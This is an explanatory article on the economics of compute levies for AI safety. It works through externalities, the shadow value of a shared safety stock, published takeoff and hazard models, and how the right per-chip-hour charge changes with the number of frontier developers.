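# Compute levies for AI safety: setting a per-unit charge when the number of developers changes

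## What a compute levy is and what it is meant to correct

A compute levy is a charge that an AI developer pays for each unit of computing it uses to train an AI model or run one for users. Economists' standard argument for such a charge is that the most capable AI models carry risks for people who had no say in building them, and a company that pays nothing for those risks has a reason to build more, and faster, than it otherwise would. The levy puts a price on the risk, and the right price depends partly on how many companies share the risk, a number that changes over time.

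### Compute and its units

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running AI models, and people in the field also use the word for the equipment. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of competing AI companies, Gan (2026) uses it to mean a company's chips, data centres and electricity, and divides their use into three categories: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. All three draw on the same chips, so chip time used to serve customers is unavailable for research. In Gan's worked scenario, half of the compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. Gan assumed these shares rather than taking them from any company's accounts.

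Training compute is the computation a developer uses to make a model. Training software runs the model on an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. Deployment compute is what the developer uses each time the finished model answers a user. Training uses compute in large blocks that a developer can plan, while deployment compute grows with the number of users and the length of the answers.

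The border between development and deployment matters less for capability than it once did. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains in mathematics, software and science from letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. Developers also use finished models to help build the next ones, which is development work even though it technically counts as deployment.

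Four units are in common use, and a made-up training run shows how they relate. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the same token count for Meta's Llama 3 and about 240 billion for OpenAI's much older GPT-3. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The developer uses 10,000 chips, each of which sustains a million billion operations a second and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling.

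| Unit | What it counts | The example run |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Single additions or multiplications | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours | One chip working for one hour | 10 million |
| Tokens | Pieces of text that the model processes | 15 trillion |
| Megawatts | The rate at which the chips draw power | 15, for about six weeks |

The ratios between these units change as the technology improves. A chip that is twice as fast does the same number of operations in half the chip-hours, so upgrading would reduce a levy charged per chip-hour but not one charged per operation. Megawatts measure a rate, so a levy on electricity has to charge either for energy used over time or for the capacity that a developer reserves. Faivre and Cen note that electricity is easy to tax because utilities already meter it, but that it is much harder to tell how much of it went to AI.

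Running a model takes less compute per token than training it, about two operations per parameter by the same rule of thumb. A model therefore has to process three times as many tokens for its users as it was trained on, 45 trillion in the example, before its deployment compute equals its training compute.

### Externalities and corrective levies

An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than the one whose decision causes it. Suppose 1,000 delivery vans share a road into a city, and one more van slows each of them by 0.6 seconds, or ten minutes in total. If an hour of a van's time is worth $30, the extra van does $5 of harm to the others, which an owner with only that van has no reason to consider. With a $5 toll, the owner sends the van only when the trip is worth at least $5 more than its other costs.

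A compute levy is a corrective levy, a per-unit charge that makes the payer take into account a cost it imposes on others. Economists also call this kind of charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, the British economist who developed the idea in the early twentieth century.

Now suppose that two firms own all the vans, 500 each. When one of them sends an extra van, half of the delay falls on its own fleet, so it takes $2.50 of the harm into account and ignores the other $2.50. If ten firms own 100 vans each instead, only a tenth of the delay falls on the sender's own fleet, so it ignores $4.50. The extra van does $5 of harm in both cases, but the firm sending it ignores more of that harm when the vans are split among more firms.

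AI already produces everyday externalities. Faivre and Cen describe how the utility AEP Ohio told households near a cluster of data centres to expect their electricity bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of the data centres' demand. A safety levy is meant to address a possible harm that is larger and much harder to price. A developer that pushes ahead gains revenue and standing, but an accident with a very capable model, or deliberate misuse of one, could harm its rivals and the public as well as the developer itself.

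Nobody can measure that harm directly. Traffic engineers can measure delay, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes with frontier AI. Gan uses a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and 25 percent as a lower case. Gan calls neither figure an estimate. A levy proportional to that probability would be three times as high in the first case as in the second. This uncertainty seems to be the weakest point of any corrective levy on frontier AI, and a more careful formula does not remove it.

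### Three aims that public debate mixes

Politicians and company executives may mean quite different things when they talk about taxing AI. Faivre and Cen distinguish three reasons for doing so: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute AI's costs and gains, and to fund the public bodies that oversee it. Redistribution is one of several uses of revenue, and it is easier to set a rate if the aims are divided slightly differently, into changing behaviour, raising revenue and paying for a service.

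A levy meant to change behaviour is set according to the harm that one more unit of compute does. It works if developers use less compute or use it in less harmful ways, and its revenue then falls. How the government uses the revenue is a separate matter. It can return all of it to the developers, provided that the refund does not grow with the compute they use, because a refund per chip-hour would cancel the charge.

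A tax meant to raise revenue, by contrast, works best when its base hardly shrinks in response. The right rate depends on how much money the government needs and what else it could tax. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a one-time tax, paid in company shares, to start a public wealth fund is an example. Such a tax is not flawed just because developers carry on as before.

A levy that pays for a service is set to cover a known bill. Ohio's special electricity tariff works similarly. According to Faivre and Cen, it makes large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less, so that households do not have to pay for power lines built for demand that never came. For AI safety, the bill might be an inspectorate's budget. If that budget is $500 million a year and developers use a billion chip-hours between them, the charge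 is 50 cents a chip-hour. If new developers arrive and total use doubles, the charge drops to 25 cents, even though the harm from each chip-hour has not halved.

One charge can serve more than one of these aims. For example, the revenue from a corrective levy could well pay for inspectors. But when the number of developers changes, the rate has to move in different directions to serve different aims, and an argument for one aim doesn't justify the rate that another needs.

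### How many frontier developers there are

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In late 2026, the number of frontier developers, n, could reasonably be anywhere from three to twelve.

Gan's scenario has three developers. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts "the four biggest AI labs", and the executives who backed a slower pace that day lead Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the six companies that signed the White House accord on AI safety in September were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia mainly makes chips, so the accord gives a count of five developers. That count omits Microsoft, which has an AI division with its own chief executive, because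 Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. It also omits every developer in China, since all six signatories are American. Bengio and colleagues give a broader count of 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which are documents that set out how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models.

These counts are all valid, but they measure different things: size, willingness to sign something, and paperwork. If the definition is relative to the best model, a company can stop being a frontier developer without shrinking, just by falling behind. How far behind is too far is a choice. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a cut-off at three months and one at a year could give quite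 different lists.

The number of developers matters for two reasons, the first of which is the one in the van example. If a catastrophe would wipe out every developer's business, and there are n developers of equal size, each one loses 1/n of what the industry loses. A developer that considers only its own loss therefore leaves out two thirds of the industry's loss when there are three developers, four fifths when there are five, and eleven twelfths when there are twelve. It could also ignore losses to everybody outside the industry, as even a monopolist could.

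The second reason is that an entrant brings its own chips and training runs, so total compute use rises unless the existing developers cut back by as much.

In Gan's model, each developer races harder as more enter. This result assumes that the danger from the industry as a whole, at a given pace, does not depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual developers may slow down as others enter, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which run from one developer to five. The effect of entry on each developer's pace therefore needs to be considered separately from its effect on total risk.

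Companies may hold back even without a levy. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each speed up or pause at any moment and that share a danger, which grows as capabilities outrun safety. When the danger is low, both race. When it is high enough, restraint is an equilibrium in which each company responds only to the current state, and racing is not, because each has too much to lose. In between, either can happen. Restraint gets harder when companies can hide their progress. If the model is right, a levy is less necessary when the stakes are highest. But the model covers only two companies, so it is weak evidence about five or twelve.

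### The pacing debate of 2026

These matters were fairly academic until September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow how fast it improves its models, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He hoped this might give "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

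The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement, followed on 29 September. It provides for four layers of control: safeguards inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. It is not legally enforceable, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or single testing method. It also sets no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops. Gan's model therefore implies that the accord leaves the race as it was, because a developer gains as much as before from taking the next step first, even though audits can make each step safer.

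Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further and outlined legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the proposal's parts: compulsory risk assessments, safety tests with government power to block a model, evaluators who work inside the companies, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Some members of Congress want an outright ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

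Amodei's five proposals are all rules, and none puts a price on compute. In an Axios article reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan regulatory capture because audits and assessments are fixed costs that a giant can absorb and a start-up cannot. A charge per unit of compute rises in proportion to the compute, so a developer with a hundredth of the compute pays a hundredth of the levy, and the charge need not keep newcomers out.

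But if entry is open, the number of developers, n, can grow, and all of them draw on the safety stock, the accumulated knowledge and capacity that keeps frontier AI safe. A government that wants to set a levy then has to settle two questions. The first is whether a levy equal to the value of what each unit of compute takes out of the stock still corrects developers' behaviour after new ones enter. The second is whether the rate should follow the average cost of running the stock down, which is the total cost divided by total compute, or the marginal cost, which is the cost of the last unit.

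## The shared safety stock and its shadow value

Both questions depend on how much the safety stock is worth and on how compute affects the stock. The stock's shadow value, v, is how much one more unit is worth to society, in money, over the unit's lifetime. Economists call it a shadow value because nobody buys or sells these units, so they have no market price.

### Capacity and knowledge

The safety stock is a mixture of capacity, which developers take up when they use it, and knowledge, which they do not.

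Capacity consists of people with limited time: evaluators who test models before release, teams that respond to incidents, and regulators. Suppose a country has 60 people who can test frontier models, and three developers share them equally, so each gets 20. If three more developers enter, each gets 10. Every model, including those of the three original developers, then either takes twice as long to test or gets half the scrutiny, even though the original developers have changed nothing.

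Knowledge consists of methods, such as ways to train a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, or to find out what is happening inside it. A sixth developer can use a published method without leaving less of it for the other five, and the method then protects the public from the sixth developer's models too. If a method prevents $50 million a year in expected losses from each developer's models, it is worth $250 million a year with five developers and $300 million with six.

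But capability can advance faster than safety knowledge, and a test that works on today's models may fail on much stronger ones. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a safety threshold that advances at a constant speed. Their two companies share a danger that begins only when the most capable model passes the threshold. Suppose capability advances by one unit a year at full speed and the threshold by half a unit. If capability starts at the threshold, a year at full speed opens a gap of half a unit. Closing that gap takes a year-long pause, and the danger lasts until the pause ends.

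*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a gentler version, in which stronger models make part of the existing knowledge obsolete. The loss depends on how far capability has advanced, regardless of how long the advance took. In one case, half of the knowledge remains useful after the advance from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. About 71 percent would remain useful after half of that advance.

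An entrant's effect on the safety stock therefore depends on how capable its models are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable company's position determines the gap between capabilities and safety knowledge, so a company that stays behind doesn't widen the gap unless its arrival makes the leader go faster. A follower still needs evaluators, though, so ten million chip-hours there may take up as much of the evaluators' capacity as ten million at the leader, but have a very different effect on the gap.

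### Deriving the shadow value

No published paper seems to derive a compute levy from a stock of this kind, but environmental economists derive taxes in a similar way for pollution that builds up over time. In *Transboundary Pollution Externalities* (2019), pollution grows with output and decays at a natural rate, and a planner chooses the tax that minimises its discounted social cost. The safety stock differs in that it is beneficial and activity depletes it. Adapting the reasoning takes five steps, illustrated here with made-up numbers for capacity, which is the easiest case to follow because one unit can be one evaluation team.

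**Step 1: how the stock changes.** Let S be the number of teams. Recruitment and training add G teams a year. A fraction d disappears each year whatever the developers do, because people leave and their skills go out of date. Each unit of compute removes a further a teams, so total compute C removes a × C:

yearly change in S = G − d × S − a × C

If recruitment adds 10 teams a year, compute removes 4, and d is 15 percent, the stock settles at 40 teams, because losing 15 percent of 40 offsets the net gain of 6.

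**Step 2: what one more team saves in a year.** Let L(S) be society's expected loss per year from accidents and misuse. The loss falls as S rises, so its slope, L′(S), is negative, and one more team saves −L′(S) a year. Suppose this saving, called the marginal loss, is $20 million a year.

The third step is to work out how long the saving lasts. An extra team depreciates at the same annual rate, d, as the rest of the stock, so a fraction e^(−d×t) of it is left after t years. If d is 15 percent, 86 percent is left after one year, 47 percent after five and 22 percent after ten.

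**Step 4** discounts later savings to their value today. At a discount rate r of 5 percent, a dollar saved in t years is worth e^(−r×t) dollars now. Decay and discounting together shrink the saving at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year, so by year five the $20 million saving has shrunk to $7.4 million in today's value.

**Step 5: the sum.** Adding up the savings over all future years gives

v = −L′(S) / (r + d) = $20 million / (0.05 + 0.15) = $100 million

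Treating the team as a $100 million investment confirms the result. The team saves $20 million a year and loses 15 percent of its value, or $15 million. That leaves $5 million, a 5 percent return, which equals the discount rate.

The social cost of a unit of compute is then a × v. If a billion chip-hours permanently removes one team, each chip-hour costs society 10 cents.

The value of a should reflect how long the capacity is lost. If a developer occupies a team for a year and then releases it, society loses the team's $20 million saving for only that year. That is a fifth of v, so five teams occupied for a year should count in a as one team lost permanently. A developer removes capacity for longer if it hires the evaluators away, or if questions from a private test leak into its training data and the test stops working.

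The result is more sensitive to the decay rate than to the discount rate, although economists usually argue more about the discount rate. Halving the discount rate to 2.5 percent raises v from $100 million to $114 million, whereas halving the decay rate to 7.5 percent raises it to $160 million. This makes v hard to estimate, because hardly anyone knows how fast safety work goes out of date.

The formula also holds only in a steady state, and frontier AI is far from one. If the marginal loss is growing by 10 percent a year because models are getting more dangerous, that growth offsets half of the combined decay and discount rates, and v is $20 million / 0.10, or $200 million. A regulator using the steady-state formula would then set the levy rate at half of what it should be.

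Entry also changes v. Suppose new developers raise the yearly drain from 4 teams to 5.5, so the stock eventually settles at 30 teams instead of 40. If the marginal loss is inversely proportional to the stock, that loss rises to $26.7 million and v rises to $133 million. When the stock is knowledge, v can rise without any drain, because each method now protects the public from more models.

### Knowledge and danger in Gan's takeoff model

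The closest published relative of this stock is the safety knowledge in Gan's model of competing AI companies, which two companion papers also use. The model covers a takeoff period, in which capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 as AI systems speed up AI research. At full speed this takes 18 months. One equation describes how knowledge, S, grows:

monthly growth of S = σ(F) × y(s)

Here σ is the yield, the amount of knowledge that a month of safety research adds when safety gets its usual 5 percent of compute. The multiplier y(s) is the factor by which learning speeds up when safety gets a larger share, s. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no compute of its own, for example because companies learn from watching models already released, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share. Raising the share from 5 to 20 percent therefore makes learning one and a half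 times as fast.

A further equation gives the hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck already:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of capability growth] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger from models of capability F for as long as they are in use. The term with k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both by the factor e^(−S), so each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

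The fitted yield is 0.086 a month, so a year of research adds 1.03 to S and multiplies the hazard at every later stage by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. Gan inferred this yield from two judgements by the AI Futures Project rather than measuring how well safety research works. The project put the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent at full speed, and at about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats the capped case as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues as usual.

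A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard over the whole period, of 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) is 0.75. A probability of 40 percent corresponds to 0.511. The pause itself accounts for 0.018 of this, since the existing model stays in use. A year of research therefore has to reduce the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, or 0.356 of its original level, which requires a yield of 0.086 a month. If the forecasters had said 60 percent instead of 40, the yield would be less than half as large.

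| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Probability of catastrophe, at full speed and with a cap on risk | 75% and 40% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| The cap as a 12-month pause | | Gan's assumption |
| Compute for capability research, safety and customers | 50%, 5% and 45% | Gan's assumption |
| Danger from models in use, as a share of the total | Half | Gan's assumption |
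| Danger in the upper half of the capability range | Three quarters of the total | Gan's assumption |
| Safety yield | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% judgement |

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) compares one of these assumptions with real figures. Anthropic reported that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. The share of its total compute was lower, because research is only part of what the company runs.

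The same paper derives a shadow value for knowledge. A small addition to S cuts all later hazard by the same proportion, so its value equals the hazard still ahead. At full speed, this value starts at 1.386, is about 1.04 after 15 months, and falls to zero over the last three months. Like v, Gan's value is the sum of everything an extra unit will prevent, but it is measured in hazard rather than money. In the baseline, knowledge never decays and the danger ends when the takeoff does, so the end of the takeoff limits how much a unit is worth, instead of the rates r and d.

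In Gan's hazard equation, a more capable model is more dangerous at any given level of knowledge. The five-step derivation leaves this out, since L depends only on the stock. The difference matters for a levy because, if compute also does harm directly by producing a more dangerous model, its full social cost is a × v plus that harm.

### How a government could measure it

Economists could start from what people would pay to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use to assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they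 faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

In Jones's model, society faces a single 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years and can spend money in the meantime to reduce it. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of output, though it was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was small or hard to reduce. None of these figures includes the value of future generations.

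Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid even a 1 percent risk, which is near the bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates. Both this paper and Jones's find that the sums at stake are very large, but their percentages don't measure the same thing. Growiec and Prettner's planner pays forever for complete safety, while Jones's pays for a decade and gets a partial reduction in risk.

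Willingness to pay gives a price for a unit of risk, but to calculate v we also need to know how much risk a unit of the stock removes. At $10 million a life, a catastrophe that killed all 340 million or so Americans would cost $3,400 trillion. The $20 million yearly saving in the example is therefore the value of cutting that catastrophe's yearly probability by about six in a billion, a change too small for anyone to detect. Jones has the same problem with the effectiveness of spending, so he assumes a value and varies it over a wide range. He ends with the open question of whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used for AI, to fund safety research.

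Replacement cost can be measured without estimating probabilities. A government can see from budgets and salaries that recruiting and training an evaluation team costs, for example, $30 million. But a team's cost equals its value only if the government has already built every team worth building. If v is $100 million for that team, there are too few teams, and a levy based on cost recovers less than a third of the harm. For capacity, replacement cost therefore works best as a lower bound, provided the country would want to replace the team.

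It works less well for knowledge, because spending more can't fully make up for lost time. In Gan's scenario, halving the hazard takes about eight months at the usual safety share, and still takes 2.9 months if all compute goes to safety, twenty times the usual amount. If capability growth has made a method obsolete, the cost of replacing it includes the danger during those months, so estimating that cost again requires the probabilities.

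That leaves expert judgement, the source of Gan's yield. An assessor could ask specialists how likely a catastrophe is with the present stock and how likely it would be with, say, 10 percent more evaluators. The difference between the two probabilities, multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe, gives an estimate of what the extra evaluators are worth. But small differences between small probabilities are hard to judge, and the people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that would pay the levy. Gan also points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

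A sensible regulator would probably use replacement cost as a floor for the value of capacity, rely on expert judgement to value knowledge, and use willingness to pay to price risk in both. The resulting figure would still be rough.

### What a tenfold disagreement does to the rate

Under the formula for v, the rate is proportional to the marginal loss. If one expert puts that loss at $20 million a year and another at $2 million, v is $100 million or $10 million, and the charge is 10 cents or 1 cent a chip-hour. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary scheme in which a go-between helps AI companies share chips and data, and charges a fee on each deal for the expected damage from the resulting speed-up. That fee is also proportional to a loss, in this case the loss if an AI system turns out to be misaligned.

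Disagreement about the probability of catastrophe has a more complicated effect. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the probability of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and that surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates cover different events and periods from the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, but they show how far apart informed people are. Gan's hazard equation can be used to calculate what safety knowledge is worth at each level of risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a piece of research cuts all later hazard by 1 percent.

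| Probability of catastrophe without the research | Cumulative hazard | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | $3.5 billion |
| 25% | 0.29 | $2.2 billion |
| 7.5% | 0.078 | $0.72 billion |
| 0.75% | 0.0075 | $0.07 billion |

Raising the probability of catastrophe from 0.75 to 7.5 percent makes the research almost ten times as valuable, but raising it from 7.5 to 75 percent makes it less than five times as valuable. When catastrophe is very likely, removing a little of the hazard does less good because the rest will probably cause one anyway. For the same reason, the threefold difference between 25 and 75 percent changes the value by a factor of only about 1.6. Disagreement among very pessimistic experts therefore matters less to a regulator than the choice between 0.1 and 1 percent, which changes the value almost tenfold.

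In Jones's results, by contrast, when the risk falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the best amount to spend drops from 15.8 percent of output to zero, because the first dollar then buys only about 30 cents' worth of safety, against about $3 in the baseline. Willingness to pay falls only tenfold. A levy should follow willingness to pay, because compute that uses up some of the stock does harm even when buying more of it is a waste of money. An expert who thinks public spending on AI safety isn't worth it can therefore consistently support a small levy.

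### Can unlike safety work add up to one number?

The derivation treats the safety stock as a single quantity, like tonnes of fish, but there are good reasons to doubt that it is one. An evaluator, a method for reading a model's internal workings and an emergency contact list have no obvious common unit. They also depend on each other. A test that reveals a dangerous model prevents nothing if nobody has the authority to stop the model's release. An index of the stock could therefore rise as tests accumulate while protection stays the same.

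Some work that companies label as safety may even increase risk by advancing capability. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can do this, and that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research than training is from serving customers. Kapelko's model has a separate symbol for the overlap. If too much of the funded work also advances capability, paying for more of it does more harm than good.

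Gan's unit is a partial answer. It measures each piece of work by how much it reduces hazard, on a logarithmic scale. If two methods independently halve the hazard, together they cut it to a quarter, and their values of about 0.69 each correctly add up to about 1.39. But if both methods catch the same failures, the hazard still falls only by half, and the sum overstates the reduction. The scale also fits poorly when the work limits the damage after an accident. An incident-response team may save many lives without changing the probability of an accident.

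A better reply is that setting a levy requires only the cost of a little more compute, not the total. Costs in money can be added even when the things behind them can't. Suppose a billion chip-hours removes 0.6 of an evaluation team, at $100 million a team, and makes 0.2 of a unit of knowledge obsolete, at $300 million a unit. Each loss costs $60 million, so the social cost is $120 million, or 12 cents a chip-hour. This calculation doesn't require converting evaluators into units of knowledge. The values reflect overlap and dependence as long as assessors value each item by what it adds to everything else in place. For example, a test that duplicates an existing one has a value close to zero.

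This reply seems right for small changes but is weaker for large ones, because each value depends on how much there is of everything else. If the number of developers doubles and evaluators become the bottleneck, the value of an evaluator rises, while a new testing method may lose most of its value because nobody is free to use it. A regulator would then have to re-estimate all the values together.

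## What a developer leaves out, and how rivals change it

If a government charges developers its full estimate of a × v, the social cost of a unit of compute, a developer that stands to lose from a weaker safety stock will use less compute than would be best. Its own potential loss already gives it a reason to hold back, so when it also pays a levy for the whole cost, it counts part of that cost twice.

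### The net marginal levy

Suppose that the frontier developers together bear a fraction q of the loss, in equal parts, and the public bears the rest. Each of the n developers then bears q/n of the cost of its own compute. What remains, 1 − q/n, is its uncounted share, and the levy should cover only that:

net marginal levy = a × v × (1 − q/n)

If a chip-hour costs society 10 cents and four developers share the whole loss equally, each already takes 2.5 cents into account, so the levy should be the remaining 7.5 cents. The table gives the right levy for other cases, in cents per chip-hour.

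| Part of the loss that developers bear (q) | 2 developers | 4 developers | 8 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 |
| Half | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.4 |
| A tenth | 9.5 | 9.75 | 9.9 |
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If developers bear the whole loss, a charge of 10 cents is twice the right rate with two developers, but 14 percent too high with eight. If they bear a tenth of the loss, the charge is about 5 percent too high even with two.

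The value of q depends on the kind of harm. When a developer occupies evaluators, the delay falls mainly on other developers waiting for tests, so q is close to 1. The harm from a catastrophe would fall mainly on people other than developers. If the frontier developers were together worth $5 trillion, they would bear about 0.15 percent of the $3,400 trillion lost in a catastrophe that killed all Americans, and even if there were only two developers, each would leave more than 99.9 percent of the loss uncounted. If a chip-hour does 2 cents of harm through delay and 8 cents through the risk of catastrophe, the levy with four developers should be 1.5 cents for the delay and almost the full 8 cents for the risk.

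For the risks that people worry about most, the number of developers hardly affects the uncounted share. New developers entering can still change the rate a good deal through a × v, because they can make the stock scarcer and each unit more valuable.

If courts make a developer compensate outsiders for the harm its models do, the developer counts more than q/n of the cost, and the levy should be lower by the extra amount it counts. Liability makes little difference for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

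When developers differ in size, q/n becomes q × s, where s is one developer's share of the industry's potential loss. If q is 1, a developer with 60 percent of the potential loss should pay 4 cents, and one with 5 percent should pay 9.5 cents. A developer's share of the potential loss may differ from its share of compute. A company with a valuable business and few chips has more reason to be careful than a newcomer with many chips and little to lose.

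### A running example in two cases

A small model shows how these rates affect the amount of compute. Its numbers are invented, and it treats everything as happening within one year, ignoring the slow build-up of the stock. Compute is in billions of chip-hours and money in hundreds of millions of dollars, so a rate of 5 means 50 cents per chip-hour.

A developer that uses x units of compute gains 10x − x²/2 from them, after paying for chips and power. One more unit is therefore worth 10 − x to it. The yearly loss from running down the safety stock is X²/4, where X is the industry's total compute, so one more unit adds X/2 to that loss. In Case A, the developers bear the whole loss in equal shares. In Case B, outsiders bear all of it.

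With four equal developers, total compute X is 4x, and one more unit causes 2x of harm. Compute is at its best level when the value of the next unit equals the harm it causes, so 10 − x = 2x, which gives 3.33 units each and a total of 13.3. Without a levy, a developer in Case A counts only a quarter of the harm and uses 6.67 units. In Case B, it counts none of the harm and uses 10.

To bring developers back to 3.33 units, the levy has to equal the harm they ignore at that level, where the next unit does 6.67 of harm. Developers ignore three quarters of that harm in Case A and all of it in Case B, so the levy is 5 in Case A and 6.67 in Case B.

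| | 2 developers | 4 developers | 8 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best total compute | 10 | 13.3 | 16 |
| Harm from the last unit at that total | 5 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Case A: total without a levy | 13.3 | 26.7 | 53.3 |
| Case A: right rate | 2.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Case B: total without a levy | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Case B: right rate | 5 | 6.7 | 8 |

Without a levy, each developer uses the same amount of compute however many rivals it has, so total compute grows in proportion to n. This is expected in Case B. In Case A, it happens because extra rivals make each unit of compute more harmful but reduce each developer's share of that harm by the same factor.

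The right rate rises in both cases as more developers enter. Between two and eight developers, it rises by 60 percent in Case B, only because the last unit does more harm when the total is larger. It nearly triples in Case A because the uncounted share also grows, from a half to seven eighths.

Suppose the government in Case A charges for all the harm the last unit does, adjusting the rate as total compute changes. Two developers then use 8 units between them instead of 10, and society loses 4 percent of the net gain it could have had. Eight developers use 14.5 units instead of 16, and the loss is 0.8 percent.

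Overcharging does more damage if the government fixes the rate at the harm calculated for the best total. With two developers, a fixed rate of 5 reduces the total to 6.7, and society is no better off than with no levy. With eight developers, the fixed rate is only one seventh too high, but compute still ends up a third below its best level, because each developer's best amount is small and even a small overcharge reduces it by a large fraction.

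With four developers in Case A, a levy at half the right rate achieves three quarters of the gain from the right rate, because the loss grows with the square of the error in compute. A government that isn't sure about q can therefore start low and still get most of a levy's benefit.

### The same share in a model of layoffs

The factor 1 − 1/n also appears in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), which models companies that replace workers with AI. A company saves wages when it automates a task, but workers who lose their income buy less, so sales fall at every company in the sector. With n equal companies, the one that automates bears only 1/n of the lost sales, and the others bear the remaining 1 − 1/n.

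Suppose a task costs $100 in wages. With the paper's illustrative values, AI does the task for $30, displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay, and workers spend half of their income on the sector's goods. Automating the task saves $70 and reduces the sector's sales by $35. A tax of $35 × (1 − 1/n) per task, where n is the number of companies, brings automation to the level that is best for the companies jointly. The tax is $17.50 with two companies and $30 with seven, and it approaches $35 as their number grows. Without it, automation is one and a half times the jointly best level with two companies, and almost twice that level with a very large number.

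In the model, workers' lost income also corresponds to losses borne by outsiders. If the government cares about workers' incomes as well as profits, it wants to reduce automation further, by an amount that doesn't depend on n. Case B is similar because the developers ignore all of the harm, however many of them there are.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider voluntary agreements. If five of seven companies decide together how much to automate, they count five sevenths of the lost sales but still ignore the two sevenths that fall on the other companies. Each member also gains by breaking the agreement. An agreement among some frontier developers would likewise ignore losses that fall outside the group, even if every member kept to it.

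The paper is purely theoretical and has no data on whether companies behave this way. It confirms the algebra of the net marginal levy, but the algebra assumes that a company takes account of the harm it does to itself.

### Whether large users count the harm they do themselves

Nobody has tested that assumption on AI developers, but economists have tested it on airlines. At a busy airport, one more flight delays all the others, including the same airline's other flights. In *Airport Congestion When Carriers Have Market Power*, Brueckner (2002) showed that in theory a monopoly airline takes into account all the delay it causes, while competing airlines consider only the delay to their own flights.

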